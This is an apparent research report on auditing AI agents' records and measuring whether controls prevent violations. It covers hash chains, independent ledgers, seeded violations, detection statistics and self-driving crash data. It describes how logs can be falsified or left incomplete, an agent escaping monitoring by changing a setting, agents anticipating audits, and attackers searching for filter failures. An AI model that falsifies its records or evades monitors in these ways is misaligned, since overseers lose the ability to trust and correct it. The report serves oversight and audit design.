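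4. "Supported" would be wrong in the second history, and "contradicted" would be wrong in the first. An auditor who must never be wrong can only answer "undecidable".

Let R(w) be the records that a history w leaves. If R(w₁) = R(w₂), and the claim is true in w₁ but false in w₂, then no sound rule that reads only R can return "supported" or "contradicted". Signing the log doesn't help, because the two emails carry the same valid signatures in both histories. A gateway helps because it records the third email, so the two histories leave different records.

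The proof covers only rules that are never wrong, whereas working auditors accept a small risk of error. An auditor might reasonably rely on a log that drops one entry in a million. But the log cannot show that rate, so the auditor has to learn it from another source.

Refuting the claim is much easier than supporting it. An auditor who finds the press email and a complete grant log with no matching grant can stop there, because nothing in the missing records could make the claim true again. To support the claim, the auditor has to rule out a violation anywhere in the month. Ten thousand properly approved emails don't do that if the agent could have sent one more without leaving a trace. A company's own log is therefore better evidence against the company than for it. (Zhao assumes that the agent and its team may leave actions out but never invent any. That is reasonable for violations, since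 few firms forge evidence against themselves.)

Zhao derives three conditions that the evidence must meet before an auditor can call such a claim supported:

- Coverage. The evidence must rule out an unrecorded violation. The usual way is a record of every relevant action that the audited party doesn't write. The auditor compares it with the agent's log in both directions, looking for actions missing from either.
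- Authorisation of the exact action. An independent record must show that a person approved this action with the details that determine its effect, such as the recipient and the attachment. Otherwise approval to "send the email" could cover any email. The IETF draft's minimum list of log fields includes the requested action but leaves out these details.
- Completeness as well as integrity. Integrity means that nobody has altered the entries in the log, and completeness means that no entry is missing. Evidence of one is not evidence of the other.

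These conditions are necessary but not sufficient. A gateway supports the claim only if every email must pass through it, and a grant doesn't show that the approver read the document. Anthropic's testers let most of the dangerous commands through, and each of those approvals would have had a grant on record.

### Testing who can check a record

In *Hearsay*, Dai, Yang and colleagues (2026) examined sixteen agent frameworks with public source code, including OpenAI's Codex and Google's Gemini CLI, and found none that keeps a record an outsider can check without trusting the framework. Three keep a log that is only ever added to, but the framework writes it itself. The other thirteen keep no such log. An AI model read the code and had to quote the file and line for each verdict. A second model, from another company, also found no independently checkable record in any framework, and differed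 only in giving one of them partial credit. Claude Code was left out because its source code isn't public.

Next, they tested whether a seal ensures that a harness writes accurate records. A seal is a signature or chain of hashes showing that a record hasn't changed since it was written. They added one to aider, a programming harness, and made aider write false records. In 14 runs it left out the model's reply, and in another 14 it added a sentence the model never wrote, stating that every test had passed. The seal verified on all 28 records, as it should have, because nobody had altered them after aider wrote them.

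Records can also be incomplete without tampering. SWE-agent, another widely used harness, accepts only one tool call at a time. If the model sends several, SWE-agent rejects the reply, prompts the model for a single call, and records neither the reply nor the rejection. It also discards some calls because of how the model phrased them. In 28 runs with GPT-5.5, 37 of the model's 412 tool calls were missing from the saved records. The missing calls affected 19 runs, whose records all looked complete.

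#### Careful readers

Dai and colleagues tested whether a skilled reader would notice a false record. They took 115 records and made a copy of each with one passage removed, changed or invented. They refined the changes until a strong model could not reliably pick the altered version when shown both side by side. Three AI models and a panel of people then judged the records one at a time.

| Reader | Altered records flagged | Clean records flagged |
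|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 49% | 5% |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 49% | 20% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 85% | 42% |
| People (majority of three) | 37% | 10% |

Claude had the best balance between catching alterations and avoiding false alarms, but it missed half of the alterations. Gemini caught more but also flagged about two in five of the clean records. Even with Claude's 5% false-alarm rate, if one record in 20 were altered, about two thirds of the records it flagged would be clean.

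Newer models may be better at detecting clumsy fabrications, but a well-made omission leaves no sign for them to detect. When asked directly whether aider's records were faithful, Claude rejected 7 of the 14 that were missing a reply and 5 of the 13 that were faithful, which is little better than guessing.

The records still helped the three models identify the software fault that the agent had worked on. The models named it correctly in 74% to 91% of runs with the records, compared with 17% or less when they saw only the final code. But they overestimated the share of their citations that rested on more than the agent's own words by 18 to 55 percentage points. An auditor who uses a model to read logs should therefore not rely on the model's opinion of how solid the evidence is.

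#### A second writer

Every harness has to call the model and act on a computer. Dai and colleagues use a separate recorder for each. One sits between the harness and the model and copies every request and reply. The other logs each program that starts on the computer and each file that changes. Both write to a ledger outside the harness's control. A simple program then compares the ledger with the harness's own record, without any AI judgement. A passage found only in the ledger was omitted from the record, and one found only in the record was invented or altered.

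In the cleanest test, the researchers fixed all the rules before 84 new runs with GPT-5.5. They then altered 66 of the resulting records, and the comparison caught 64. It reported no invented or changed text in any of the 84 clean records. It reported missing tool calls in 15 of them, and SWE-agent had in fact omitted those calls. By the rule of three, the true false-alarm rate could be as high as 3.6%. The researchers later tested two more harnesses under the same rules. The comparison raised no false alarms in another 56 clean records and caught 52 of 56 alterations.

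In an earlier test, the comparison caught 109 of 115 alterations in records it had never seen, but it also flagged 37 of the 115 clean records under the exemptions the researchers had named beforehand. Most of these flags came from harmless differences, such as a final output that the harness never sends back to the model. After the researchers added exemptions for such cases, the number of clean records flagged fell to one. A company that installs a second writer should therefore expect false alarms at first, while it learns which harmless differences its own software produces.

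The researchers also tried to defeat their own system.

- They gave a model the rules and the ledger and asked it to slip one invention into each of 100 records. The comparison caught all 65 attempts that used new text, but missed all 35 that reused a genuine sentence from the same record. After a one-line repair, it caught all 50 attempts in the second round. The repaired version wrongly flagged 2 of 21 clean records from one harness.
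- They made a harness tell the model that a failed test had passed, so that the same lie entered both the record and the copied messages. The log of programs exposed it, because a program that fails returns a different exit code from one that succeeds. This worked in all 11 runs where the harness lied and raised no alarm in 14 honest ones.

One of the two missed alterations changed "failed" to "passed" in the last output of a run. The harness never sends that output to the model, so the message recorder didn't capture it.

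The tasks were all programming jobs of at most seven minutes, and one team ran everything. A ledger of messages also proves only that the model wrote a statement, which may be false. If an agent claims to have read every file when it hasn't, the harness's record and the ledger will still match. The auditor then has to compare the claim with the agent's actions, such as the files it opened.

### What seals and attested hardware expose

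A digital signature shows that the holder of a secret key approved an entry and that nobody has changed it since, so its value depends on who holds the key. *KYA* (Quadri, 2026) describes an open-source system that protects its logs with a simpler method. The same secret key both creates and checks the seal, so anyone who can check a log can also forge it. Quadri assumes that a trusted operator holds the key, which means the first version can reassure the operator but not an outsider.

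A hash chain links a log's entries by computing each entry's hash hᵢ from its content eᵢ and the previous entry's hash, so hᵢ = H(eᵢ, hᵢ₋₁). If someone edits entry 40, its hash changes and no longer matches the one used to compute entry 41's hash. But an operator who controls the whole log can recompute every hash from entry 40 onwards, and the rewritten chain will verify.

If an outside witness keeps a copy of the log's latest hash, the operator cannot secretly rewrite earlier entries, because the hash chain would no longer match that copy. The witness can be an auditor, a timestamping service or a public blockchain, and it does not need access to the log.

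Bindschaedler, Botha and Siebenbrunner (2026), in *Agent Flight Recorder*, tested their system's protections by tampering with a log of 10,000 simulated actions at ten positions. A plain hash chain exposed every reordering and nine out of ten edits and deletions, missing only those to the last entry, because no later entry depended on it. It never exposed a fork, in which an operator keeps two versions of the log and shows them to different people. Sealing the entries in batches protected the last entry, and publishing each batch's hash on a blockchain exposed the forks. The full system detected all the tampering in the test, but the test covered only actions that the recorder had already received. Bindschaedler and colleagues say explicitly that completeness is not a goal of their design.

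They recommend a blockchain mainly for disputes between organisations that haven't agreed on a neutral party. In an ordinary audit, both sides have already accepted an auditor, who can hold the hashes at almost no cost.

Attested hardware addresses the separate worry that the operator has tampered with the recorder. *Making AI-Assisted Grant Evaluation Auditable without Exposing the Model* (2026) explains its two parts. A trusted execution environment is a region of a processor that isolates a program even from the computer's operating system. Remote attestation is a signed statement from the processor containing a hash of the program it loaded, which an outsider can compare with the hash of the approved version. Bindschaedler and colleagues suggest running the gateway for an agent's tool calls this way, so that an auditor could check that nobody had modified the gateway.

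Attested hardware runs bad code just as it runs good code, as *AI Identity* (2026) points out. The hash is therefore informative only if someone trustworthy has inspected the program behind it. *Crypto x AI, AI x Crypto* (2026) describes a way to link an audit of the code to its hash, which would let outsiders rely on the audit without seeing the code. Attackers can also compromise the hardware. SecurityWeek reported that researchers at Purdue University and Georgia Tech had extracted secret keys from Intel and AMD processors by placing a device between the processor and its memory. With such keys, an attacker can run AI workloads without the protection they are supposed to have. Because the attack requires physical access, it is less of a concern with remote hackers than with an auditee that keeps the hardware in its own building.

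| Measure | What it exposes | What it misses |
|---|---|---|
| Signature | Changes by anyone without the key | Changes by the key holder, false entries, missing entries |
| Hash chain kept by the operator | Edits, deletions and reordering by someone who doesn't rebuild the chain | A rebuilt chain, false entries, actions never recorded |
| Hash chain with an outside witness | Rewriting after the witness received the hash, and different versions for different readers | Entries that were false from the start, actions never recorded |
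| Attested hardware | A recorder that runs unapproved code | Flaws in the approved code, actions that avoid the recorder, some physical attacks |
| Second writer | Omitted, invented or changed entries on the channels it sees | Actions on other channels, collusion between the writers |

### Is a signed log enough?

Many proposals for governing agents rely on signed logs. In *Behavioral Governance for Autonomous AI Agents* (Kaul, Lan and Gupta, 2026), a checkpoint examines each action before it happens and issues a signed receipt that names the exact version of every policy it applied, so an auditor can later recheck the decision. This is a good way to document approvals, but Kaul and colleagues assume that every action passes through the checkpoint and that every receipt reaches the log. An auditor checking whether the log is complete would need to verify both assumptions, because valid receipts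 for some actions don't rule out other actions that have none.

*Auditable Agents* (2026) grades logs on a four-step scale, from weakest to strongest: no protection, append-only logs, hash chains, and signatures. Only two of the approaches it surveys have any cryptographic protection or other way to reveal tampering, so most developers would improve their evidence by adding a signature. But the scale measures only integrity, so a log with a valid signature on every entry would get the top grade even if half its entries were missing.

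The best argument for signed logs is that a company usually discovers an entry is embarrassing only after something has gone wrong. If a witness receives a new hash of the log every few minutes, it is by then too late to remove the entry. The company will also find it hard to disown a violation recorded in its own signed log. To hide anything, someone must leave it out at the time, before knowing what an investigator will look for.

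That is valuable protection against a cover-up, but not against software that drops entries by accident, as SWE-agent did, or an agent that expects an investigation and writes its log accordingly. Signed logs can refute many claims and preserve honest records, but a company that claims its log is complete needs a record that the governed system didn't write. The law doesn't yet fill this gap. Article 12 of the EU's AI Act will require high-risk systems to allow automatic logging, but as Zhao notes, it doesn't specify which records would settle a given claim or who should write them.

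### Actions that avoid every recorder

A record-keeper other than the governed system can miss an action that takes an unexpected route. For example, METR found that an agent at Anthropic could escape monitoring by changing one setting. Sardianos and colleagues propose that outside witnesses number the entries on each channel, so that a missing entry leaves a gap. This would reveal that someone had suppressed entry 57, but not that an agent had acted without using the channel, because that action would never have received a number.

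The most reliable solution is to leave the agent no route around the recorder. In the tests with GPT-5.5, Dai and colleagues blocked all network access except through the recorder, and no connection outside it succeeded in any of the 84 runs. This is practical for short programming tasks in a closed environment, but much harder for a personal assistant that needs a browser, an email account and its owner's bank details.

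An operator that cannot close every route can at least list them. Sardianos and colleagues want operators to sign and publish, before the system starts, which channels they record and which they know they don't. An investigator could then distinguish evidence that nobody collected from evidence that has gone missing. An auditor can also use the list to decide how far to narrow the claim. For example, the records may support "every email through our gateway had a grant" but not "every email had a grant."

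Recording actions where they take effect closes some of the remaining gaps. For example, a bank records a payment no matter which program the agent used to make it. Such records also distinguish what an agent did from what it only tried to do. *Soei* (Khan and Kumar K S, 2026) studied 45 real sessions with programming agents and found that 40 of the 3,548 file changes the agents requested never succeeded, although a log of requests would have listed them as done.

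Even a well-placed recorder may lose entries when it is busy. *Separation of Duties for Privileged LLM Agents* (2026) notes that research has concentrated on making logs impossible to alter, and focuses instead on whether they stay complete and fast under real load. An auditor could check for lost entries with little effort by performing a known number of harmless actions at the busiest hour and counting how many appear in the log.

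### A second writer on the same payroll

All three sources of records in the email case belong to the same firm. Zhao treats the server and the gateway as independent because neither the agent nor its team controls them. This is sensible if the firm's managers want to know whether the agent follows the rules. It is less convincing when the firm tells a regulator or a customer that the agent does, because one executive could order the IT department and the agent's team to change their records together.

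Sardianos and colleagues accept that no design can defeat a dishonest recorder if one organisation controls all the records. The best an investigator can do is check them against another organisation's records for inconsistencies. Dai and colleagues could do this because the company that supplied the model kept its own copies of the conversations. They retrieved the supplier's copies of all 708 model calls from the 84 runs, and every one matched their ledger exactly. This comparison would have exposed an operator who had rewritten the ledger. Supplier copies are not always available, though. For the two harnesses added later, the supplier returned only 426 of 584 calls.

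This check doesn't work for the companies that matter most, because when OpenAI or Anthropic runs its own model inside its own systems, the supplier and the operator are the same company. An outside record would have to come from someone else, such as a cloud provider, the owners of the websites that the agent contacts, or an auditor who installs a recorder on the company's network. Hugging Face's records of the July attack were of this kind, but they covered only what the agents did to Hugging Face.

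A second writer inside the company is still much better than none. The company can put it in a department with separate administrators and a different boss, and send the ledger's latest hash to the auditor every hour. To fake the record, people in both departments would then have to agree on the lie within the hour and keep quiet about it afterwards. An auditor should report that this arrangement provides strong evidence when the concern is a misbehaving agent or a careless team, but weaker evidence when the concern is a dishonest company.

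### Cost and privacy

Independent recording adds little computing overhead. Dai and colleagues' recorder delayed each model call by about a thousandth of a second. The ledger took up 2.78 times as much storage as the records it checked, but they think this ratio could fall to 1.08. Bindschaedler and colleagues' recorder needed 512 bytes per action. They estimate that publishing hashes for 100,000 actions, in batches of 100, would cost $2.30 on a low-cost blockchain and $6,885 on the main Ethereum network. Staff time probably costs more, since someone has to write comparison rules for each record format, investigate mismatches and administer a separate system. Sardianos and colleagues leave open whether their more ambitious design, which records all messages between agents and every change to their memory, would be affordable at full scale.

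Privacy is the more serious objection, because a second writer may keep a second copy of everything the agent handles. Khan and Kumar K S found strings resembling passwords or access keys in 1,326 raw log records, from 16 of their 45 sessions. If such logs were sent to an outside auditor, they could be stolen from the auditor too.

Their solution is a ledger that stores hashes and basic facts about each action but none of the content. It was a fifth of the size of the raw logs and contained none of the suspicious strings. An auditor cannot use such a ledger to find out what the agent wrote, but many claims can be checked without knowing that. In the email case, the auditor only needs to check that the attachment's hash in the grant matches the one at the gateway, which doesn't require opening the document. Zhao therefore recommends that a second writer keep only the fields the decision rule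 needs. Short, guessable items such as email addresses need extra protection, since anyone can hash a list of likely addresses and look for a match.

If the auditor may need the content later, the company can encrypt each action with its own key. An auditor investigating three actions out of a thousand then gets three keys and cannot read the rest. Bindschaedler and colleagues warn that this depends on the company's cooperation, and that if the encrypted content is lost, the hash proves only that a record once existed.

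Companies also have good reasons to delete old content. Sardianos and colleagues suggest keeping the hashes for years and the content for a shorter time. The AI Act requires logs to be kept for at least six months, but lawsuits often take longer. If a customer or a court still has a copy of a deleted record, the old hash can show whether that copy is genuine.

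## Measuring whether controls prevent violations

An auditor with a complete record can count how often an AI system broke a rule. Companies and regulators usually want to know more than that, such as whether a control stops most violations or whether one system is safer than another. A correct count can still mislead them on these questions. Self-driving cars are a good example because companies have reported the cars' failures to governments since 2014.

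### Counting the failures of self-driving cars

Lin, Guo and colleagues (2026), in *When Compliance Data Masquerades as Evaluation*, compare three kinds of data about self-driving cars, which answer different questions.

Disengagement reports record how often a car's automation switched off during testing. California used to require them from every company testing on its public roads. The count included times when test drivers took over as a precaution, so a company with cautious drivers looked worse than one with reckless drivers, and any company could improve its figure by testing on quiet roads. According to California's Department of Motor Vehicles (DMV), companies didn't have to report disengagements for cars operating under a deployment permit. The DMV dropped the requirement in 2026, and its *Final Statement of Reasons* explains that the reports "did not provide meaningful safety insights".

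Since 2021 the US road safety regulator, NHTSA, has required companies to report crashes involving automated driving, mainly so that it can find defects and order recalls. The reports are useful for that, but they don't include mileage, so a company may report more crashes than another just because it has more cars on the road.

Mileage-adjusted studies compare self-driving cars' crashes per mile with those of human drivers in the same places. They come closest to showing whether the cars are safer, but only for the roads and conditions they cover. *Rise of the machines* (Teoh, Kidd and Riexinger, 2026), a study of this kind for the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS), began with 1,692 federal crash records from 2021 to 2024. It excluded many duplicates, along with records of cars under manual control, incidents off public roads, and events that weren't really crashes, such as a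 parking gate's arm hitting a car. That left 736 crashes, 372 of which involved driverless cars run by Waymo.

Companies had to report even tiny scrapes, whereas human drivers often report nothing. IIHS's *Waymo’s driverless cars crash less often than people* (2026) estimates that the police never hear about roughly half of all crashes and a third of those with injuries. Teoh and colleagues therefore read every crash description and judged whether a reasonable person would have reported it, which changed the answer.

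| What counts as a crash | Number | Crashes per million miles |
|---|---|---|
| Waymo, driverless: every crash in the cleaned federal data | 372 | 7.4 |
| Waymo, driverless: crashes that a reasonable person would, or might, report to the police | 64 | 1.28 |
| Human drivers in the same areas: crashes reported to the police | 900,509 | 4.06 |

Waymo's cars crash nearly twice as often as human drivers by the first definition, but 68% less often by the second. The second comparison is much fairer, but it depends on three people's reading of short and partly redacted descriptions. Teoh and colleagues did lean against Waymo by counting crashes they had marked only as "maybe", which made up 39 of the 64. Without those, Waymo's rate would have been 88% lower than the human rate.

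### Exposure, scope and who decides what counts

Exposure is the number of opportunities for something to go wrong. Miles driven are a reasonable measure for cars, but choosing a measure for an AI agent is harder, and a poor choice can hide a serious problem. Suppose an agent takes a million actions in a month, of which 400 are deletions, and 20 of those deletions are forbidden. The agent broke the rule in 0.002% of its actions but in 5% of its deletions. It could only break the rule when it deleted something, so an auditor should normally use the second figure and be suspicious of a company that publishes only the first.

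The scope of a study matters just as much. Waymo's driverless cars did not use freeways during the study. Their crash rate was 76% below the human rate in Phoenix but only 35% below it in San Francisco, so the average for four cities is weak evidence about a fifth. Nearly half of the Waymo cars in the 64 crashes were empty, which lowers the number of injuries without making the driving better. Streetsblog USA's *Waymo Surpasses The Way-Too-Low Human Driver Safety Bar* (2026) objects that a crash study also leaves out cars that pass school buses or block emergency vehicles. An AI company's violation count can have similar gaps. If it includes only leaked passwords, a control against leaks will look just as effective when customers' addresses are also leaking.

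In *Measurement as governance in and for responsible AI*, Jacobs (2021) argues that people who decide what to measure are making governance decisions, often without admitting it. Using a measure as a target also changes behaviour. If a company rewards teams for having few reported violations, reports may fall without any drop in actual violations.

The company often has the only data on exposure, so excluding it from the measurement isn't a good solution. Waymo voluntarily publishes its mileage but its competitors don't, so Teoh and colleagues could not calculate the competitors' crash rates. Lin and colleagues accept that many evaluations would be impossible without the operator's data. They want operators to disclose how they collected the data and defined each event, and outsiders to repeat the analysis where they can.

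An outsider can also calculate how large an error in the operator's data would change the conclusion. Waymo would have had to overstate its mileage more than threefold to hide a crash rate as high as the human one. Such a large overstatement is hard to believe in a figure this closely watched, so the finding that Waymo crashes less is fairly safe even though Waymo supplies the mileage. It would be less safe if a 5% error could reverse it. Waymo claims 82% fewer injury crashes than human drivers, and Teoh and colleagues found 81% fewer for an earlier period, but both figures depend on Waymo's mileage.

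Recent counts may also be too low because harm takes time to appear. An agent might leak a password in March that a thief first uses in August. *Evidence Sufficiency Under Delayed Ground Truth* (Solozobov, 2026) studied this "blind period" by introducing artificial changes into data on about 590,000 payment transactions and withholding which payments were fraudulent. Automatic checks on the incoming data caught every change in the kinds of payment customers made, but missed changes in which payments were fraudulent when the payments looked the same. No check on incoming data alone can catch these, so an auditor has to wait for the outcomes or label the latest figures as provisional.

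### How many clean trials a claim needs

Suppose a control fails with an unknown probability *p* each time a tester tries it, and that it passes *n* independent trials in a row. The probability of such a clean run is (1 − *p*)ⁿ. The 95% upper limit is the value of *p* at which a clean run would happen only 5% of the time:

(1 − *p*)ⁿ = 0.05, so *p* = 1 − 0.05^(1/*n*) ≈ 3/*n*

The rule of thumb used earlier puts the upper limit on the failure rate at about 3/*n* after *n* clean trials, or 1% after 300. The 3 comes from the natural logarithm of 0.05, which is about −3. A company that claims a rate below 1 in 10,000 needs about 30,000 clean trials. If one trial fails, the limit rises to about 4.7/*n*, so a single failure in 300 trials is compatible with a true rate as high as 1.6%.

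The formula explains why a clean record on the worst kinds of harm is often weak evidence. Waymo's driverless cars had no fatal crashes during the study's 50 million miles, but human drivers in the same areas had only about one every 45 million miles. Waymo's record is therefore compatible with a fatal crash rate nearly three times the human rate. Ruling out a rate above the human one would have taken about 136 million miles without a fatal crash. AI companies have the same problem with rare disasters, and no realistic number of tests will prove that an agent causes a disaster less than once in a billion actions.

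The trials must also be independent. A tester who writes 30 attacks and words each one ten ways has 300 prompts, but if all ten versions of an attack succeed or fail together, only 30 count, and the limit is 10% instead of 1%. The tester must also draw the trials at random from the situations the claim covers, because 300 clean trials on short programming jobs don't show how well the control performs when the agent works alone overnight.

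The limit also rises if the tester notices only a share *s* of the failures, much as it does when a model recognises some of the tests. Each trial then produces a noticed failure with probability *ps*, so the limit becomes 3/(*ns*). If the tester notices half of the failures, 300 clean trials are consistent with a failure rate of up to 2%. Most reports of clean tests leave out *s*, which amounts to assuming that the tester notices every failure.

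### Planting violations to measure detection

Testers usually estimate *s* by planting violations and counting how many the control or auditor finds. They prepare several kinds of violation that can't do real damage, then insert them into ordinary work at random times without telling the people who run the control.

If a monitor finds 48 of 60 seeded violations, its estimated detection rate is 80%, with a 95% interval of about 68% to 88% because the sample is small. An auditor can use this estimate to correct a count of real violations. If the monitor found 24 in a month, it probably missed about six more, for a total of 30, and the interval for the detection rate puts the total between 27 and 35. The estimate also corrects the upper limit on the failure rate when trials detect no violations. A cautious auditor would use the bottom of the interval and conclude from 300 such trials that the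 failure rate could be as high as about 1.5%.

*AgentGuardian* (2026) reports a test of a control that learns what an agent normally does and blocks departures from it. The control caught 18 of 20 planted violations, all ten in one application and eight of ten in another. The result is promising, but with only 20 cases, the true detection rate could plausibly be anywhere from 70% to 97%.

Larger samples don't help if the planted violations are unlike the real ones. If half of all real violations are crude and the monitor catches 80% of them, while the other half are subtle and it catches 10%, its true detection rate is 45%. A tester who plants only crude violations will measure 80%. If the monitor then finds 24 real violations, the tester will conclude that there were 30 in all, when there were probably about 53.

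Planted violations are more realistic when they are based on past incidents, but those are only the incidents somebody noticed, which are likely to be the ones that are easy to detect. It is better to add violations written by people who know how the control works and want to beat it, and to publish a separate detection rate for each kind. Some of the planted violations should be kept secret from the company, as Apollo Research's were when it tested Anthropic's automatic check.

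### Why detection rates need false-alarm rates

A control that blocks everything catches every violation, so a detection rate on its own is meaningless. The share of alarms that are real depends on the detection rate *d*, the false-alarm rate *f* and the proportion *v* of actions that are violations:

share of alarms that are real = *vd* / (*vd* + (1 − *v*)*f*)

Suppose an agent runs 10,000 commands a day and ten are dangerous. Monitor A catches 90% of the dangerous commands and wrongly flags 1% of the harmless ones, so it raises about 109 alarms a day, of which nine are real. Monitor B catches 80% and wrongly flags 0.1%, so it raises about 18 alarms, of which eight are real. If a person has to check each alarm, Monitor B may well prevent more harm despite its lower detection rate. Somebody who sees a hundred false alarms a day is likely to start dismissing alarms unread, much as Anthropic's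 testers refused fewer dangerous commands after approving dozens of harmless ones.

Controls can also make an agent less useful without raising a false alarm. The agent may give up on legitimate work or keep asking the user for permission. In the extreme case, it does nothing and therefore never breaks a rule. *Measurement Without Validity* (Caban, 2026) cites a review of ten well-known tests for AI agents in which do-nothing agents passed 38% of the tasks in an airline booking test. A low violation rate should therefore always appear next to the share of tasks completed.

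Both rates also depend on being able to tell a violation from an innocent action. When people or models make that judgement, their raw agreement can be misleading. Two judges who each flag 5% of cases at random will agree about 90% of the time, because both usually say "no violation". Cohen's kappa is a statistic that corrects for this:

kappa = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)

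Two judges who answered at random would score zero on a measure of agreement corrected for chance. Caban surveyed 55 papers on evaluating AI agents and found that 26 gave no such measure. Caban chose the papers to illustrate common problems, so this isn't an estimate for the whole field. Sometimes a simple program can replace the judges, for example by checking whether a forbidden email left the server.

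### Attackers don't choose at random

The limit of 3/*n* applies to situations like the ones the tester sampled, but an attacker looks for situations where the control fails. If a filter fails on one request in 10,000, an ordinary user may never see it fail, but an attacker who uses a program to send 30,000 varied requests has a 95% chance of getting at least one through. The attacker can then reuse the successful request, so the filter's failure rate for that attacker may be close to 100%.

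For example, Trajectory Labs made 720 attacks on Anthropic's agent, and none succeeded. The formula gives an upper limit of about 0.4% on the failure rate, but only for the kind of attacks this firm would write in the time it had. A cleverer attacker might succeed on the first try. A more accurate summary would describe the effort, including how many people attacked the control, how long they spent, what they knew about it and whether they could adapt after each failure. A long, unsuccessful search by skilled people who can read the filter's code is good evidence that the filter works, but nobody can convert it into a failure rate.

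This problem can be avoided for some rules. *Don't Make Models Guess Security and Safety* (2026) tests guardrails written as ordinary program code, which check an agent's action against a fixed rule and block it if it doesn't comply. In 20% to 78% of task runs without these guardrails, depending on the model and the tasks, agents broke rules that the code could have enforced. With the guardrails, such violations were impossible by design, and the agents completed at least as much of their work.

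The zero in that result follows from how the program works, so it isn't really a measurement. An auditor would verify it by reading the code and confirming that the agent has no other way to act. This is much stronger protection against an attacker than thousands of clean trials, but it works only for rules precise enough to write as code, such as "never refund more than $500", and not for rules like "never mislead a customer".

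### Testing whether the control made the difference

A low violation rate doesn't show that a control works, because the agent might have committed few violations without it. The cleanest way to measure the control's effect is to give an agent the same tasks with and without it.

*Organizational Control Layer* (2026) tested whether controls prevent violations by AI agents that negotiate deals. It ran the same 50 negotiation profiles under several arrangements. One only stated the rules in the agent's instructions, another added a guard for the minimum price, and a third used a reference monitor, a program that checks each action before it takes effect.

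| Control | Runs in which a violation took effect | Runs that ended in a valid deal | Average rounds |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 94% | 6% | 3.1 |
| Rules in the instructions | 98% | 2% | 3.0 |
| Price guard | 42% | 50% | 3.3 |
| Reference monitor | 0% | 62% | 8.4 |

Putting the rules in the instructions did not reduce violations here. The apparent increase amounts to two runs out of 50, which could easily be chance. The price guard prevented more than half of the violations. The monitor prevented all of them, although the true violation rate could still be as high as about 6% after 50 clean runs. Negotiations with the monitor also took nearly three times as long, and 38% ended without a valid deal. The full version of the system, which helps an agent recover after a blocked action, also had no violations, and it reached more valid deals in fewer rounds than the versions that only block.

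This is good evidence that the monitor caused the drop, because the profiles were the same and the violation rate fell by 94 percentage points. A company that installs the monitor might see a smaller drop. Agents without a control broke the rules in almost every one of these negotiations, and a company whose agents rarely misbehave has far fewer violations to prevent.

*Multi-Agent AI Safety as an Institutional Design Problem* (2026) compares six sets of rules and enforcement on fixed tasks, and separates attempted violations from those that take effect. This distinction is useful for any test of a control. If an agent keeps trying to break a rule and a guard stops it every time, safety depends entirely on the guard, and a single gap could be serious. If the agent also tries less often, there is a second layer of protection.

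#### A worked example

The imaginary firm from earlier, whose agent maintains a database, adds a filter that examines each command. The firm claims that the filter prevents most forbidden deletions. To test this, an auditor first defines "forbidden deletion", then picks 2,000 past jobs at random. The auditor has the agent do each job twice on a copy of the database, once with the filter and once without, in random order.

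| | No violation with the filter | Violation with the filter |
|---|---|---|
| No violation without the filter | 1,936 jobs | 4 jobs |
| Violation without the filter | 52 jobs | 8 jobs |

Without the filter, 60 jobs (3%) ended in a forbidden deletion. With it, 12 did (0.6%). The filter therefore reduced violations by 80%, or 2.4 percentage points. The uncertainty depends on the jobs whose result changed, with *b* = 52 and *c* = 4:

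standard error = √(*b* + *c* − (*b* − *c*)²/*n*) / *n* ≈ 0.37 percentage points

The 95% interval for the reduction is about 1.7 to 3.1 points, so chance is a very unlikely explanation.

The four jobs that went wrong only with the filter may have done so by chance, since an agent can behave differently each time it does the same job. Or the filter may have blocked a harmless command and led the agent to run a worse one instead. Running each job a second time without the filter would show how many results change by chance alone.

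The auditor must also check that it detects the same share of violations with the filter on as with it off. Suppose tests with seeded violations show that the auditor catches 80% of forbidden deletions when the filter is off but only 40% when it is on, because the agent switches to indirect methods that are harder to detect. Raw counts of 60 and 12 then become corrected totals of 75 and 30, and the reduction is 60% instead of 80%. If the auditor had caught 80% in both conditions, the correction would not have changed the percentage reduction.

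Finally, the auditor compares how many jobs the agent finished and how often it asked for help. *Correct Precedents Induce Policy Violations in On-Device LLM Agents* (2026) is a good model for this. It studies whether an agent that has seen a guard allow one item will break the rule on a similar but restricted item. For each proposed fix, it counts ordinary work left undone, extra questions to the user, and failures to carry out the permitted item. Before collecting the data for each confirmatory test, the researchers recorded their design, analysis and the wording of possible conclusions in a time-stamped file.

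#### Trials in real use

Replaying old jobs on a copy can't fully show how the filter performs in real use, because the agent may recognise the test and the engineers who would normally supervise it are absent. To measure the effect in real use, the firm could introduce the filter in stages, for example by switching it on for three more of its 12 teams each month, in random order. Until the last group starts, the auditor can compare teams that have the filter with teams still waiting for it. If the firm installs a better model in the second month, violations will fall in all the teams. An auditor who only compared violations before and after the filter was switched on would attribute that fall to the filter, but comparing teams over the same period avoids this mistake.

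Random order matters because managers would otherwise tend to give the filter first to the most careful teams or to the ones in the most trouble. Assigning whole teams is also usually better than assigning single jobs, because an engineer who dislikes the filter might move risky jobs to a session without it.

Some teams will turn the filter off. The auditor should still count them in the group that was supposed to have it, which statisticians call an intention-to-treat analysis. Leaving them out would remove the people who found the filter most annoying, who may also do the riskiest work. Counting them measures the effect of introducing the filter, including people's avoidance of it, which is normally what a customer or regulator wants to know.

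The main obstacle is the number of jobs a trial needs. If one job in 1,000 ends in a violation and the filter halves that rate, a trial needs about 47,000 jobs in each group for an 80% chance of detecting the difference. If the starting rate is one in 100,000, it needs about 4.7 million in each group. Assigning whole teams rather than individual jobs increases these numbers, because jobs within a team tend to resemble each other. A large AI company handles enough work for such trials, but most of its customers can run them only for common violations. For rare ones, they have to rely on replayed jobs and seeded violations.

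### New York's hiring-algorithm law

The controls governments impose on AI need measuring too. New York City's Local Law 144 applies to employers that use automated tools to choose whom to hire or promote. They must have the tool independently audited every year for bias by sex, race and ethnicity. They must also post a summary of the audit on their website and tell candidates about the tool. The city's Department of Consumer and Worker Protection enforces the law. In December 2025 the New York State Comptroller, who audits public bodies, published a review of how well the department had enforced it between July 2023 and June 2025.

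The department examined 32 companies' posted bias audits and found one case of non-compliance, while the Comptroller's auditors reviewed the same 32 companies and found at least 17 potential cases, according to DLA Piper's *Critical audit of NYC’s AI hiring law signals increased risk for employers* (2026). Timko and Schmidt report in *NY State Audits Local Law 144 Enforcement, NYC Promises Improvements* that the 17 potential cases concerned the quality of the bias audits, the independence of the auditors, the data and methods, and how companies posted the results.

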